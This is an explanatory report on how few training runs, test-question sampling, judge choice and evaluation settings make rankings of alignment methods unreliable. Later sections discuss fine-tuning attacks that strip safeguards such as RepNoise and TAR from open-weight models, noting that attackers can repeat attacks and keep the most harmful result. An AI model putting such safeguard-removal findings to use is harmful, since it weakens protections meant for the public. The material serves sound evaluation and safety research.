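# Uncertainty in Rankings of Alignment Methods Built on Few Runs

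## What a table of alignment methods ranks

An alignment method is a procedure meant to make an AI model safer or bring its behaviour closer to what people want. Some methods train the model further, while others put a safeguard around it or make its safety training harder to undo. Researchers usually compare methods by applying each one to a model, scoring the result on a test and sorting the scores into a table. The method at the top counts as the best, and other people then adopt it or try to beat it. How much the order can be trusted depends on how each score was produced, and often a score comes from one training run on one model.

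### Methods, base models, runs and seeds

In preference training, for example, a developer changes how a language model responds by using pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the answer that people preferred. The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences. An algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) then trains the language model to give answers with a high predicted reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. The step is larger for pairs that the model still gets wrong.

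A comparison of two methods on one base model, the model to which they are applied, is already a small ranking. In one test, Rafailov and colleagues applied two methods, DPO and PPO, to the same version of the open language model GPT-J, which already had some training in summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the new summaries with human-written ones, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%.

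A run is one complete application of a method to a base model, followed by an evaluation of the result. Two runs with the same data and settings rarely produce the same score, because training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. The seed is the number that fixes those choices. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned one model with five seeds on 13 language tasks and found that no seed, including the popular choice 42, was better on every task. Fixing the seed therefore makes a run easier to repeat but doesn't make its score more typical. Even with a fixed seed, repeated runs can differ, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, describe this source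 of variation as partly irreducible.

### Five invented methods

Suppose five methods, A to E, all start from the same base model, and the score is the percentage of harmful requests the trained model declines. A method's true score is the average it would get over infinitely many runs under stated conditions, which can be known here because the example is invented. The table gives two separate runs of each method.

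| Method | True score | First run | Rank | Second run | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74.0 | 72.8 | 3 | 74.7 | 2 |
| B | 73.0 | 75.3 | 1 | 70.9 | 3 |
| C | 72.0 | 71.7 | 4 | 75.1 | 1 |
| D | 71.5 | 74.1 | 2 | 70.1 | 4 |
| E | 68.0 | 69.1 | 5 | 67.4 | 5 |

The two sets of runs differ only in their seeds. Method A is truly the best, but it ranks first in neither set. A paper based on the first set would recommend B, with D as runner-up, while one based on the second would recommend C, which came fourth in the first set.

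The errors in the table are consistent with a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard deviation is the typical distance of a single score from the average (precisely, the square root of the average squared distance). If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of runs fall within one standard deviation of the true score and about 95% within two. A's true score is only one point above B's, so B beats A in about 36% of single-run comparisons. A comes first in only about half of tables like this one, while E, which trails the rest by a wide margin, comes last in about four out of five.

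Real tables can have the same shape. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight models by how consistently each recovered the structure of a prompt when asked repeatedly, then resampled the prompts at random many times and re-ranked the models each time. The bottom model kept its place in 99% of the resamples, the top two in 68% each, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The top model's score was based on three prompts, compared with 22 for the second. Sarkar varied the prompts and didn't train any models, so these percentages don't apply to training runs. But when the entries near the top of a table are close together, we should expect the same pattern, with a clearly weaker entry much easier to identify than the best one.

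Averaging over several runs makes a ranking more reliable, but the improvement is slow. The standard error is the typical error of an estimated average. For independent runs, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. In the invented example, using four runs per method instead of one reduces the standard error from 2 points to 1, and using sixteen reduces it to half a point. B's chance of finishing above A falls from 36% with one run to 24% with four and about 8% with sixteen.

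A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. Method C's two runs average 73.4. If the standard deviation is known to be 2, the interval runs from 70.6 to 76.2, which contains C's true score of 72.0. Usually, though, the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs, and two runs give a very unreliable estimate. Student's t, the usual correction for a small sample, widens C's interval to roughly 52 to 95. With one run, the researcher can't estimate the standard deviation at all, and can't calculate an interval for run-to-run variation without using one from other data.

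A method's rank is its position after sorting by score, and it doesn't show how far apart the scores are. A and B are one place apart, as are D and E, but the true gaps are 1 point and 3.5 points. A method also has a true rank, which is its position by true score, and the published rank is an estimate of it. A method's published rank can change even when its own score doesn't, because a neighbour had a lucky run.

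### Best on which models, over which runs, by which measure

"The best method" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the base model and the statistic used to compare methods. In the example, A is best on one base model, by the average over many runs. Someone who will train a model once and deploy the result may care more about bad runs than about the average. Suppose that B's scores had a standard deviation of half a point, while A's stayed at 2. The worst of ten runs would then average about 72.2 for B and 70.9 for A. A would still be better on average, but B would be safer to run once.

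Rankings also depend on the choice of score. In *How to judge a competition*, a guide for organizers of machine-learning contests, Pavão observes that the final order of methods is usually very sensitive to the metric, and that a cash prize can go to a winner whose score is not significantly different from the others'. In the comparison of DPO with PPO, the 61% and 57% were measured at a sampling temperature of zero, where temperature controls how much randomness goes into each answer. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's held up much better, so the four-point difference isn't a general property of the two methods.

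### The parts of a score

Statisticians handle this by writing a score as a sum. For method *i* on base model *j* in run *k*:

score(*i*, *j*, *k*) = overall mean + method effect(*i*) + model effect(*j*) + method-by-model interaction(*i*, *j*) + run error(*i*, *j*, *k*) + measurement error(*i*, *j*, *k*)

The overall mean is the average score across all the methods and base models compared. The method effect is how far a method's average across models lies above or below that mean, and the model effect is how far a base model's average across methods lies above or below it. The interaction is the part of a score specific to one pairing, as when a method suits one base model but not another. Run error comes from the random choices in training. Measurement error comes from the choice of test questions, the sampling of the model's answers, and the way a judge marks them. Hagmann and colleagues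 break down the scores of language-processing systems in this way and argue that researchers should include such sources of variation in the analysis instead of trying to remove them.

Some numbers make the sum less abstract. Add a second base model to the invented example, and let the true scores there be 60 for A and 63 for B. Over the two models A then averages 67 and B averages 68, so the overall mean is 67.5 and the method effects are −0.5 and +0.5. The first base model is the easier one, with a model effect of +6. On it the interaction is +1 for A and −1 for B. The first run in the table now comes apart like this:

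- A: 67.5 − 0.5 + 6 + 1 − 1.2 = 72.8
- B: 67.5 + 0.5 + 6 − 1 + 2.3 = 75.3

The last number before each equals sign combines run error and measurement error. B's observed lead of 2.5 points consists of a real advantage of 1 point across the two models, minus 2 points from the interaction, plus 3.5 points from the combined error. A researcher with one run on one model sees only the 2.5 and cannot recover the other three numbers.

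The model effect cancels out of the difference between two methods because it raises or lowers both equally, so comparing them on one shared base model is fairer than comparing scores from different papers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) relies on the same cancellation for AI agents, where the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, can raise every model's score by the same amount without changing their order. All other effects remain in the difference, and the experimental design determines which of them a researcher can separate.

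| Design | Separable | Still mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One run on one model | Nothing | Method effect, interaction, run error, measurement error |
| Several runs on one model | Chance variation as a whole | Method effect and interaction |
| One run on each of several models | Average lead over those models | Interaction, run error, measurement error |
| Several runs on each of several models | Method effect, interaction, chance variation | Run error and measurement error |
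| The same, with repeated evaluation of each trained model | Also the part of measurement error that changes between evaluations | Run error and any effect of the fixed test questions |

Several runs on one model can establish that method A beats method B on that model, but no number of them can show whether A is better in general. If each method is run once on each of several models, the spread of A's lead across models reflects both chance and the interaction between method and model. It therefore gives a fair standard error for the average lead, provided that the models resemble the ones the reader cares about. If B beats A on one of the models, this design can't show whether that reversal is real or due to chance.

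The same limit applies wherever there is only one observation per combination. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, repeats of the same task, model and scaffold are so rare that the three-way interaction cannot be separated from leftover variation. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied benchmarks marked by a language model and had every judgment made three times because "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor".

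*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) uses a fuller design, comparing two kinds of mathematics training data on five base models with three seeds each. The same kind of data won in all 15 combinations of model and seed, so the order looks solid, but the size of the lead ranged from 8.2 percentage points on Gemma to 16.2 on Qwen. The paper's 95% intervals come from resampling the test problems while holding the trained models fixed, so they leave out variation between seeds. The paper states this and lists the results for each seed separately. An interval printed beside a score may thus cover only one source of error, and readers have to check which one.

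### How often papers repeat their runs

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, checked the full text of 42 papers and found evidence of repeated training in 10: 1 of 15 on reasoning, and 9 of 27 on agents or groups of agents. Of the available counts, this one is the closest to preference training. The papers are not a random sample and are about making models more capable, but the training is similar in kind and cost. The survey's checklist for future papers lists variation over at least three seeds as "recommended", not "required".

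Older and broader counts show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 review by Steven Bethard of 85 computational-linguistics papers, more than half of which used seeds in a questionable way and 24 of which relied on a single fixed seed. Anand audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that used a language model as a judge. About one in five stated whether the evaluation had been repeated, and slightly under half reported any uncertainty. Repeating an evaluation takes much less compute than repeating training, so the audit probably makes the field look more careful about repeated training runs than it is.

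Fewer sources count how many base models a paper uses. *Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues findings that a language model extracted from conference papers. Most of its findings from ICLR 2025 rest on one model and one dataset, although a few cover as many as 19 models. It leaves out models that a paper's authors trained themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about alignment methods.

There seems to be no count of how often AI safety research in particular uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The closest is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% did so. Alignment was the subject of 8.1% of the 445, or roughly 36 benchmarks, but the review gives no separate figure for them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, also relies on the general 16% figure,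 and adds the fair caution that a missing uncertainty analysis doesn't make every reported difference noise. Safety researchers could do better or worse than this average.

In machine learning on graphs (networks of linked items), the share of papers that report standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to roughly 80% since 2022, according to *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026). Cost is the obvious obstacle to the same shift in research on large language models. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to do research, states that repeating full training runs was not feasible within its compute budget and that this is common for large-scale agent training.

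Repeating only the end of training with several seeds can partly remedy a shortage of runs. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used DPO to compare several ways of cleaning preference data on Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. One version of the data got two full runs, but the second used a different build of the training software as well as a different seed, so the gap between them can't be attributed to either. The paper calls one of its comparisons, which had a single seed per build, underpowered, meaning too small to detect a plausible difference. It then adds five seeds for each version of the data, which was feasible because only steps 1,000 to 1,254, the last part of training, were repeated. The five runs therefore share their first 1,000 steps, and any luck in those steps affects all of them.

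## Variation from test questions, sampled answers and evaluation settings

A model's score can vary even when the model itself is fixed after training. This measurement error comes from the questions, the sampled answers, the judge, and settings such as the prompt template and scoring rule. A longer test reduces only part of this error.

### The choice of questions

A safety test with 300 harmful requests is a sample of the requests that its authors could have included. A model that declines 80% of these 300 might decline 77% or 84% of another 300. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from an imaginary, endless pool, so that the ordinary statistics of sampling apply. If every answer counts as either safe or unsafe, then

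standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of safe answers and *n* the number of questions. With *p* = 0.8 and *n* = 300 this is √(0.16/300) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from 75.5% to 84.5%. Halving its width would take 1,200 questions.

The formula fails in a case that matters for safety, when the model declines all 300 requests. The standard error is then zero, even though a model that complies with 1% of such requests would still decline all 300 about 5% of the time.

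The formula also requires the questions to be independent. A test might take 60 harmful requests and disguise each one in five ways. If a model responds the same way to all five versions of a request, the 300 questions provide only as much information as 60, and the standard error is 5.2 points instead of 2.3. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which includes the correlations within each group of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

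Neither version covers the kinds of question that a test leaves out. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a toxicity benchmark without coded hate speech will give precise but incomplete estimates.

### Two models, one set of questions

A ranking depends on differences between scores. Suppose method A's model gives safe answers 80% of the time and method B's model 76%. If the two models had answered separate sets of 300 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 3.4 points. The 95% interval for A's lead would run from −2.6 to 10.6 points, so B's model could be the better one.

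Usually, though, both models answer the same questions, and the analysis can use this. For each question, let *d* be A's result minus B's, with 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Then

standard error of the difference = √(Var(*d*)/*n*), where Var(*d*) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose the 300 questions divide like this:

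| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 219 | 21 |
| A unsafe | 9 | 51 |

The models agree on 270 questions. A's lead of 4 points comes entirely from the other 30, of which A wins 21 and B wins 9. Under the new calculation, the same scores give a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval from 0.5 to 7.5, which excludes zero.

Pairing helps because some requests are hard for almost every model. A test that happens to contain many of them lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that shared drop. Miller recommends the paired calculation whenever it is practical, since it requires nothing extra.

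A paired comparison requires both models to answer the same questions. In Sarkar's ranking of eight models by consistency, two models from the developer MiniMax scored 0.96 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, but largely on different prompts. Only two prompts had results from both models, and both scored 1.00 on those prompts.

Comparing more than two entries also raises the chance of a false positive. Six models make 15 pairs, and if each test has a 5% chance of finding a difference that isn't there, one false result among the 15 would not be surprising. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired method to any number of models. In a test of six open models on 1,497 shared questions, claims about their order held up only when the analysis accounted for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

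### Sampled answers

A language model normally picks each word, or part of a word, at random according to a set of probabilities, so it may refuse a harmful request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. The seeds controlled how the models sampled their answers, and no model was retrained. A language model then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the flip rate, the percentage of prompts whose label changed at least once across the five answers.

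| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

At temperature 0 a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so in theory its answers and their labels should not change between runs. In practice, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of the prompts, probably because of rounding differences in parallel computation. The judge also gave different labels to Qwen's five texts for 9 of the 154 prompts on which those texts were identical.

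Larsen also measured how often a single answer disagreed with the majority label for its prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 1.3% at temperature 0, 9.7% at temperature 1, and 7.5% with all temperatures pooled. The five or twenty answers that determine the majority include the one being tested, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

These errors partly cancel in the total score. If a model refuses each of 30 prompts half the time and treats another 270 the same way every time, the standard deviation of the score from sampled answers is √(30 × 0.25)/300, or 0.9 points, well below the 2.3 points from the choice of questions. A flip rate of 20% is worrying for anyone who wants to know whether a model will refuse a particular request, but it doesn't mean that the total score is off by 20 points.

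Asking every question several times and averaging the results reduces this error. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

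Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get the same effect with less compute. A model that answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, at a lower temperature, always get the first right and the second wrong. The variation then comes from which questions are on the test, so averaging over repeated answers can't remove it. The evaluator has also measured the model at a different setting from the one people will use.

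Sampling error makes up a larger share of the total error in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the error from the questions but none from the sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that, after pairing, sampling usually contributed more error than the questions did. In one example, the models solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. An unpaired comparison with one answer per problem then needs a gap of 11 points for significance at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging several answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

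Wang also gives a rule of thumb for readers who see only a published score. On many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference with one answer per question is about the same as the standard error of a single score. For 300 questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is again 2.3 points, so a lead of less than about 4.5 points is weak evidence that one trained model is better than the other.

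### Repeated attempts by agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, so an early difference between runs can affect everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which ask an agent to fix real software problems. Each combination was run ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

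Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread. One pair of attempts at that setting had identical first 93 tokens. In one attempt, the agent then planned to "search" for a piece of code, looked in a single file and produced a faulty patch. In the other, it planned to "check" the source, looked through a whole directory and solved the task. Temperature 0 also lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, which supports Miller's warning.

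In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They gave seven recent models 100 programming tasks, with five attempts at each. The 95% intervals were ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks, but only ±0.4 to ±1.9 for repeated attempts. They conclude that rerunning the agents barely changes the scores and that most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the benchmark.

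The two sets of results are compatible. The narrow intervals in ExpertCrowd-SWE are for an average of five attempts, which divides the error by √5. Undoing that division gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 2.2 points for a single pass through the benchmark, close to what Bjarnason and colleagues measured. In their benchmark, a 35% success rate on 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.1 points, so the choice of tasks is also the larger source of error if the aim is to estimate one agent's general ability.

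When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing them task by task removes some of the error from the choice of tasks, and it removes more when the agents are similar. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points, but the paired interval ran from −1.4 to 9.7 even with five attempts per task. The two models did well on rather different tasks (the correlation between their task scores was 0.42), so pairing removed only part of the error. At the other extreme, Wang describes two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint, for which the error from the choice of tasks on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the error from sampled answers. Two alignment methods applied to one base model are probably closer to Wang's case, and for them repeated attempts may well be a better use of compute than extra tasks.

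### Judges

Many safety scores depend on a judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an answer is harmful. Repeating the judgment shows how much one judge's decisions vary, but decisions vary more between judges. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one judge mark the same answers ten times and then compared three judges. The standard deviation between judges was two to four times that within one judge.

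In Larsen's data, changing the judge moved a safety score, the refusal rate, by 6.6 points. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the same 35,005 answers from two models. Llama counted 87.0% of them as refusals and Haiku counted 80.4%.

Messing measured how much such differences increase the true uncertainty. In one test, three judges scored 141 answers to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, using several wordings of the judging instructions. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's safety and political-ideology applications, standard errors that ignored the choice of judge and wording were 53% to 70% too small.

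A 95% interval calculated from one judge and one wording can become less reliable as data are added, because it narrows around that judge's verdict instead of the average over all judges and wordings. Messing calculated such intervals using comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the overall average only 78% of the time, less often than with 100.

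This evidence concerns the scores themselves more than the ranking. If one strict judge marks every entry, its strictness lowers all the scores and cancels out in the differences between them, much as the difficulty of a base model does. But the ranking can change if the judge is more lenient towards one entry than towards the others, and Messing's model doesn't include this interaction.

Anand measured it, using 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each). With one judgment per answer, the error variance of a system's score relative to the others is

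*V*(system × question)/*n*_q + *V*(system × judge)/*n*_j + *V*(remainder)/(*n*_q *n*_j)

where *V* stands for variance, *n*_q is the number of questions and *n*_j the number of judges. Adding questions shrinks the first and last terms but leaves the middle one alone. A benchmark with a single judge therefore has a limit on its reliability, the share of the variance between observed scores that reflects true differences. The limit is *V*(system)/(*V*(system) + *V*(system × judge)), however many questions the test has.

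For questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Anand estimated this limit at 0.60 with a panel of nine judges that included a deliberately weak one, and at 0.80 with six current judges. The problem was much smaller when judges compared two answers directly instead of giving each a mark from 0 to 5, which raised the limit to 0.99. In direct comparisons, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so judges need to compare each pair in both orders.

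The effect of the judge on a safety ranking depends on the test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses a jailbreaking study in which replacing a rule-based judge with ChatGPT reversed which of two Claude models looked more vulnerable. *Membrane* (2026), a study of safeguards for AI agents, reports a replay of all 14,584 stored judge calls with a judge from an unrelated model family. On the AgentHarm benchmark, the two judges agreed on more than 99.6% of calls for every safeguard, no score moved by more than 0.3 points, and the ranking stayed the same. When a safeguard blocks a request on AgentHarm, the episode ends, so the judge has fewer and probably easier decisions to make than in a test that grades how harmful an answer is.

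### Prompt templates and scoring rules

Evaluators also choose settings that the benchmark leaves open. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested whether these choices can change the ranking of three open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B). It varied the prompt template, the temperature, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring rule. One scoring rule extracts the answer from the model's written response, while the other takes the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The test covered 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings across five alignment-related benchmarks.

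Their flip rate concerns pairs of models, unlike Larsen's, which concerns prompts. If model X scores higher than model Y in *N*₊ of the *N* settings and lower in *N*₋, then

flip rate = min(*N*₊, *N*₋)/*N*

A rate of 0 means the order never reverses, and the maximum of 0.5 means half the settings favour each model. The table gives the highest rate for any pair and how many of the six possible orders of the three models occurred.

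| Benchmark | Subject | Settings | Highest flip rate | Orders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 48 | 0.479 | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 0.438 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 48 | 0.354 | 5 |
| XSTest | Exaggerated refusal | 48 | 0.292 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 0.250 | 3 |

On XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, an evaluator could have produced any of the six possible orders of the three models by choosing the settings. One of the six appeared only with sampling at temperature 0.7. On TruthfulQA, one pair of models came out in its less common order in 23 of 48 settings, a rate of 0.479. Part of this came from mixing the two scoring rules, since the highest rate for any pair fell to 0.361 among settings that used the written answer and to zero among those that used the probabilities. Changing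 the questions had less effect. Three selections of 80% of the TruthfulQA questions gave the same order in all four settings that Li and colleagues checked.

The flip rate ignores the size of a lead, so a reversal between two nearly equal models counts as much as one between models with very different scores. Li and colleagues limit their claims to three models of similar size, compressed to 4-bit precision, and one fixed set of at most 295 questions per benchmark. They picked the settings by hand, so the rates don't estimate how often real evaluators would disagree. They also ran no jailbreak tests. The most important limit for this report is that *SafetyRepro* ranks finished models from different developers, not alignment methods. Models trained from the same base model with different methods may respond to a template in similar ways, which would make reversals rarer, but safety training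 can also change how a model follows formatting instructions.

Parupudi (2026) found similar results in a larger study of general knowledge and reasoning tests, *There Is No Neutral Harness*, which gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 settings. The score of one model, Gemma 4 31B, ranged from 31% to 89%. Four models came first under at least one setting, but two of them took 24 of the 26 first places. The other two came first once each, by margins of one question and three questions. The scoring rule mattered more than the wording of the prompt or the order of the answer options.

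For agents, the scaffold is one of these settings. Messing reanalysed results for 17 models under six scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks. The published intervals, which accounted only for variation between repeated attempts, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. When the intervals also accounted for models responding differently to different scaffolds, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

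### What a longer test cannot measure

All these calculations hold the trained models fixed. Suppose that retraining with a new seed changes a method's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 300 questions and a score of 80%, sampling the questions adds a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 2.3²), or 3.1 points. It falls to 2.1 with 3,000 questions and 2.0 with 30,000, but adding more questions can't bring it below the 2 points that come from retraining.

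A paired comparison on 30,000 questions could therefore establish almost beyond doubt that one trained model gives safe answers more often than another. That is enough evidence on that point for someone choosing which of the two models to deploy, but someone choosing which method to use on the next model still has only one run of each. The answers contain no information about how much a second run would have differed from the first.

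## Variation between training runs of one method

Rerunning a method with a new seed can produce quite a different score. For some safeguards, the difference between a good run and a bad one is almost as large as the safeguard's whole effect.

### What differs between two runs

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that the seed in its fine-tuning runs controlled the order of the training examples and the initial values of the weights that LoRA adds. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's original weights and trains a pair of small matrices, A and B, beside each of many layers. Usually A starts with random values and B with zeros, so their product is zero and runs with different seeds start out behaving identically. The first update to B depends on A, however, so the runs diverge at the first training step.

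The order of the data affects the trained model because the model learns from small batches of examples, and each batch changes the weights that the next update starts from. The learning rate, which scales the updates, usually falls towards the end of training, so an example tends to have more influence if it comes while the rate is high.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of chance, because the model trains on answers it samples itself. A different answer may earn a different reward and so change the model that generates the next answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three base models through five sequences of stages, with three seeds each, and repeated every stage for every seed. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed, but when group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method, followed it, DPO's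 effect depended on the base model and the measure.

Rounding differences can make even two training runs with the same seed diverge almost immediately. In short tests for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the training losses (the error that training tries to reduce) of two such runs matched for two steps and diverged at the third. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Pham and colleagues in which differences of this kind alone changed a model's overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and its accuracy on a single class of inputs by up to 52.4%.

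### How a small difference grows

Consider a model with a single weight *w*. Each training step subtracts the slope of the loss at *w*, multiplied by the learning rate η. If a second run has the weight *w* + δ, with δ very small, then after one step the gap between the runs is about

new gap = (1 − η*h*) × δ

where *h* is the curvature of the loss, the rate at which its slope changes. In a gently curved valley, η*h* lies between 0 and 2 and the gap shrinks. The gap grows if the loss curves downwards, as it does near the top of a ridge, or if the valley is so steep that each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. Growth of 1% per step is enough to multiply the gap by about 145 over 500 steps and by about 21,000 over 1,000.

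Experiments show the same pattern in real models, which have billions of weights and different curvature in different directions. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made extremely small changes to networks during training. Early changes reliably sent otherwise identical runs towards different solutions, but the effect shrank rapidly the later a change was made. If preference training behaves the same way, repeating only the last part of a run, as *First-Order In-Context Shapley* did to save compute, probably underestimates the variation between complete runs.

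Differences between runs can also grow during fine-tuning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) studied unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data, and repeated its experiments on one model with four seeds. The 95% intervals were narrow for the first few steps, then widened steadily. Two methods that look clearly different early in training may therefore be hard to tell apart later.

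### RepNoise and TAR with five seeds

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, and a small amount of fine-tuning is often enough to remove its refusals. RepNoise and TAR are meant to prevent this. RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, pushes the model's internal representations of harmful material towards random noise. TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), starts in a similar way and then trains the model against simulated attacks so that the protection survives fine-tuning.

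Both methods did well in their original tests. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated some of those tests on the released models with the original code and settings. For RepNoise, the original code kept the training examples in a fixed order, so the published test involved no randomness. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each fine-tuning test five times with different seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, but in two of the three settings, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as Llama-2-7B-Chat without the safeguard.

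For TAR, the measure was accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Guessing gives 25%, and the protected model started near that level. In the published results, two of three fine-tuning tests failed to raise its accuracy and the third raised it to about 45%. All three published accuracies again fell within the range of the five new runs, but the highest accuracy among those runs was above 60% in every test. Tamirisa and colleagues report 70.5% for the unprotected model.

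The original papers thus reported results that their tests could produce, but they didn't show how much another run might differ. Qi and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning attack, on one released copy of each protected model, so their experiment can't measure any further variation that might come from training the safeguard again with a new seed.

Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed the result for TAR. They repeated one fine-tuning attack with five data orders and plotted the loss, which stays high as long as the safeguard resists. All five curves stayed at the same high plateau for 500 steps, then varied until the test ended at 1,000 steps. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues describe the original claim as resistance to up to 5,000 steps.

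### Ranking by the worst run

Someone who wants to remove a safeguard can repeat the fine-tuning and keep the most harmful model. A safeguard's security therefore depends on its worst run, and ranking two safeguards by their average over runs can put them in the wrong order.

This example compares two hypothetical safeguards, F and G, by the percentage of harmful requests that the model obeys after an attack, so a lower score is better. Four in five attacks on F leave the score at 10%, but one in five breaks the safeguard and raises the score to 75%. G is weaker but steadier, with an average score of 30% and a standard deviation of 2 points. The table gives the expected score of the most harmful model after different numbers of attacks.

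| Attempts | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 30 |
| 2 | 33 | 31 |
| 5 | 54 | 32 |
| 10 | 68 | 33 |
| 20 | 74 | 34 |

F has the better average, but G is safer against anyone who makes at least two attempts. A researcher who tests F once has an 80% chance of seeing no failure, and one who tests it five times still has a 33% chance of seeing none.

G's column follows a general rule for scores with a bell-shaped distribution. The expected worst of *n* runs lies *c* standard deviations beyond the average, where *c* is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so the expected worst score declines slowly as runs are added. F has only two possible outcomes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which rises much faster. A researcher needs to check the individual runs for signs of a second group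 of outcomes before using the bell curve to predict a worst case.

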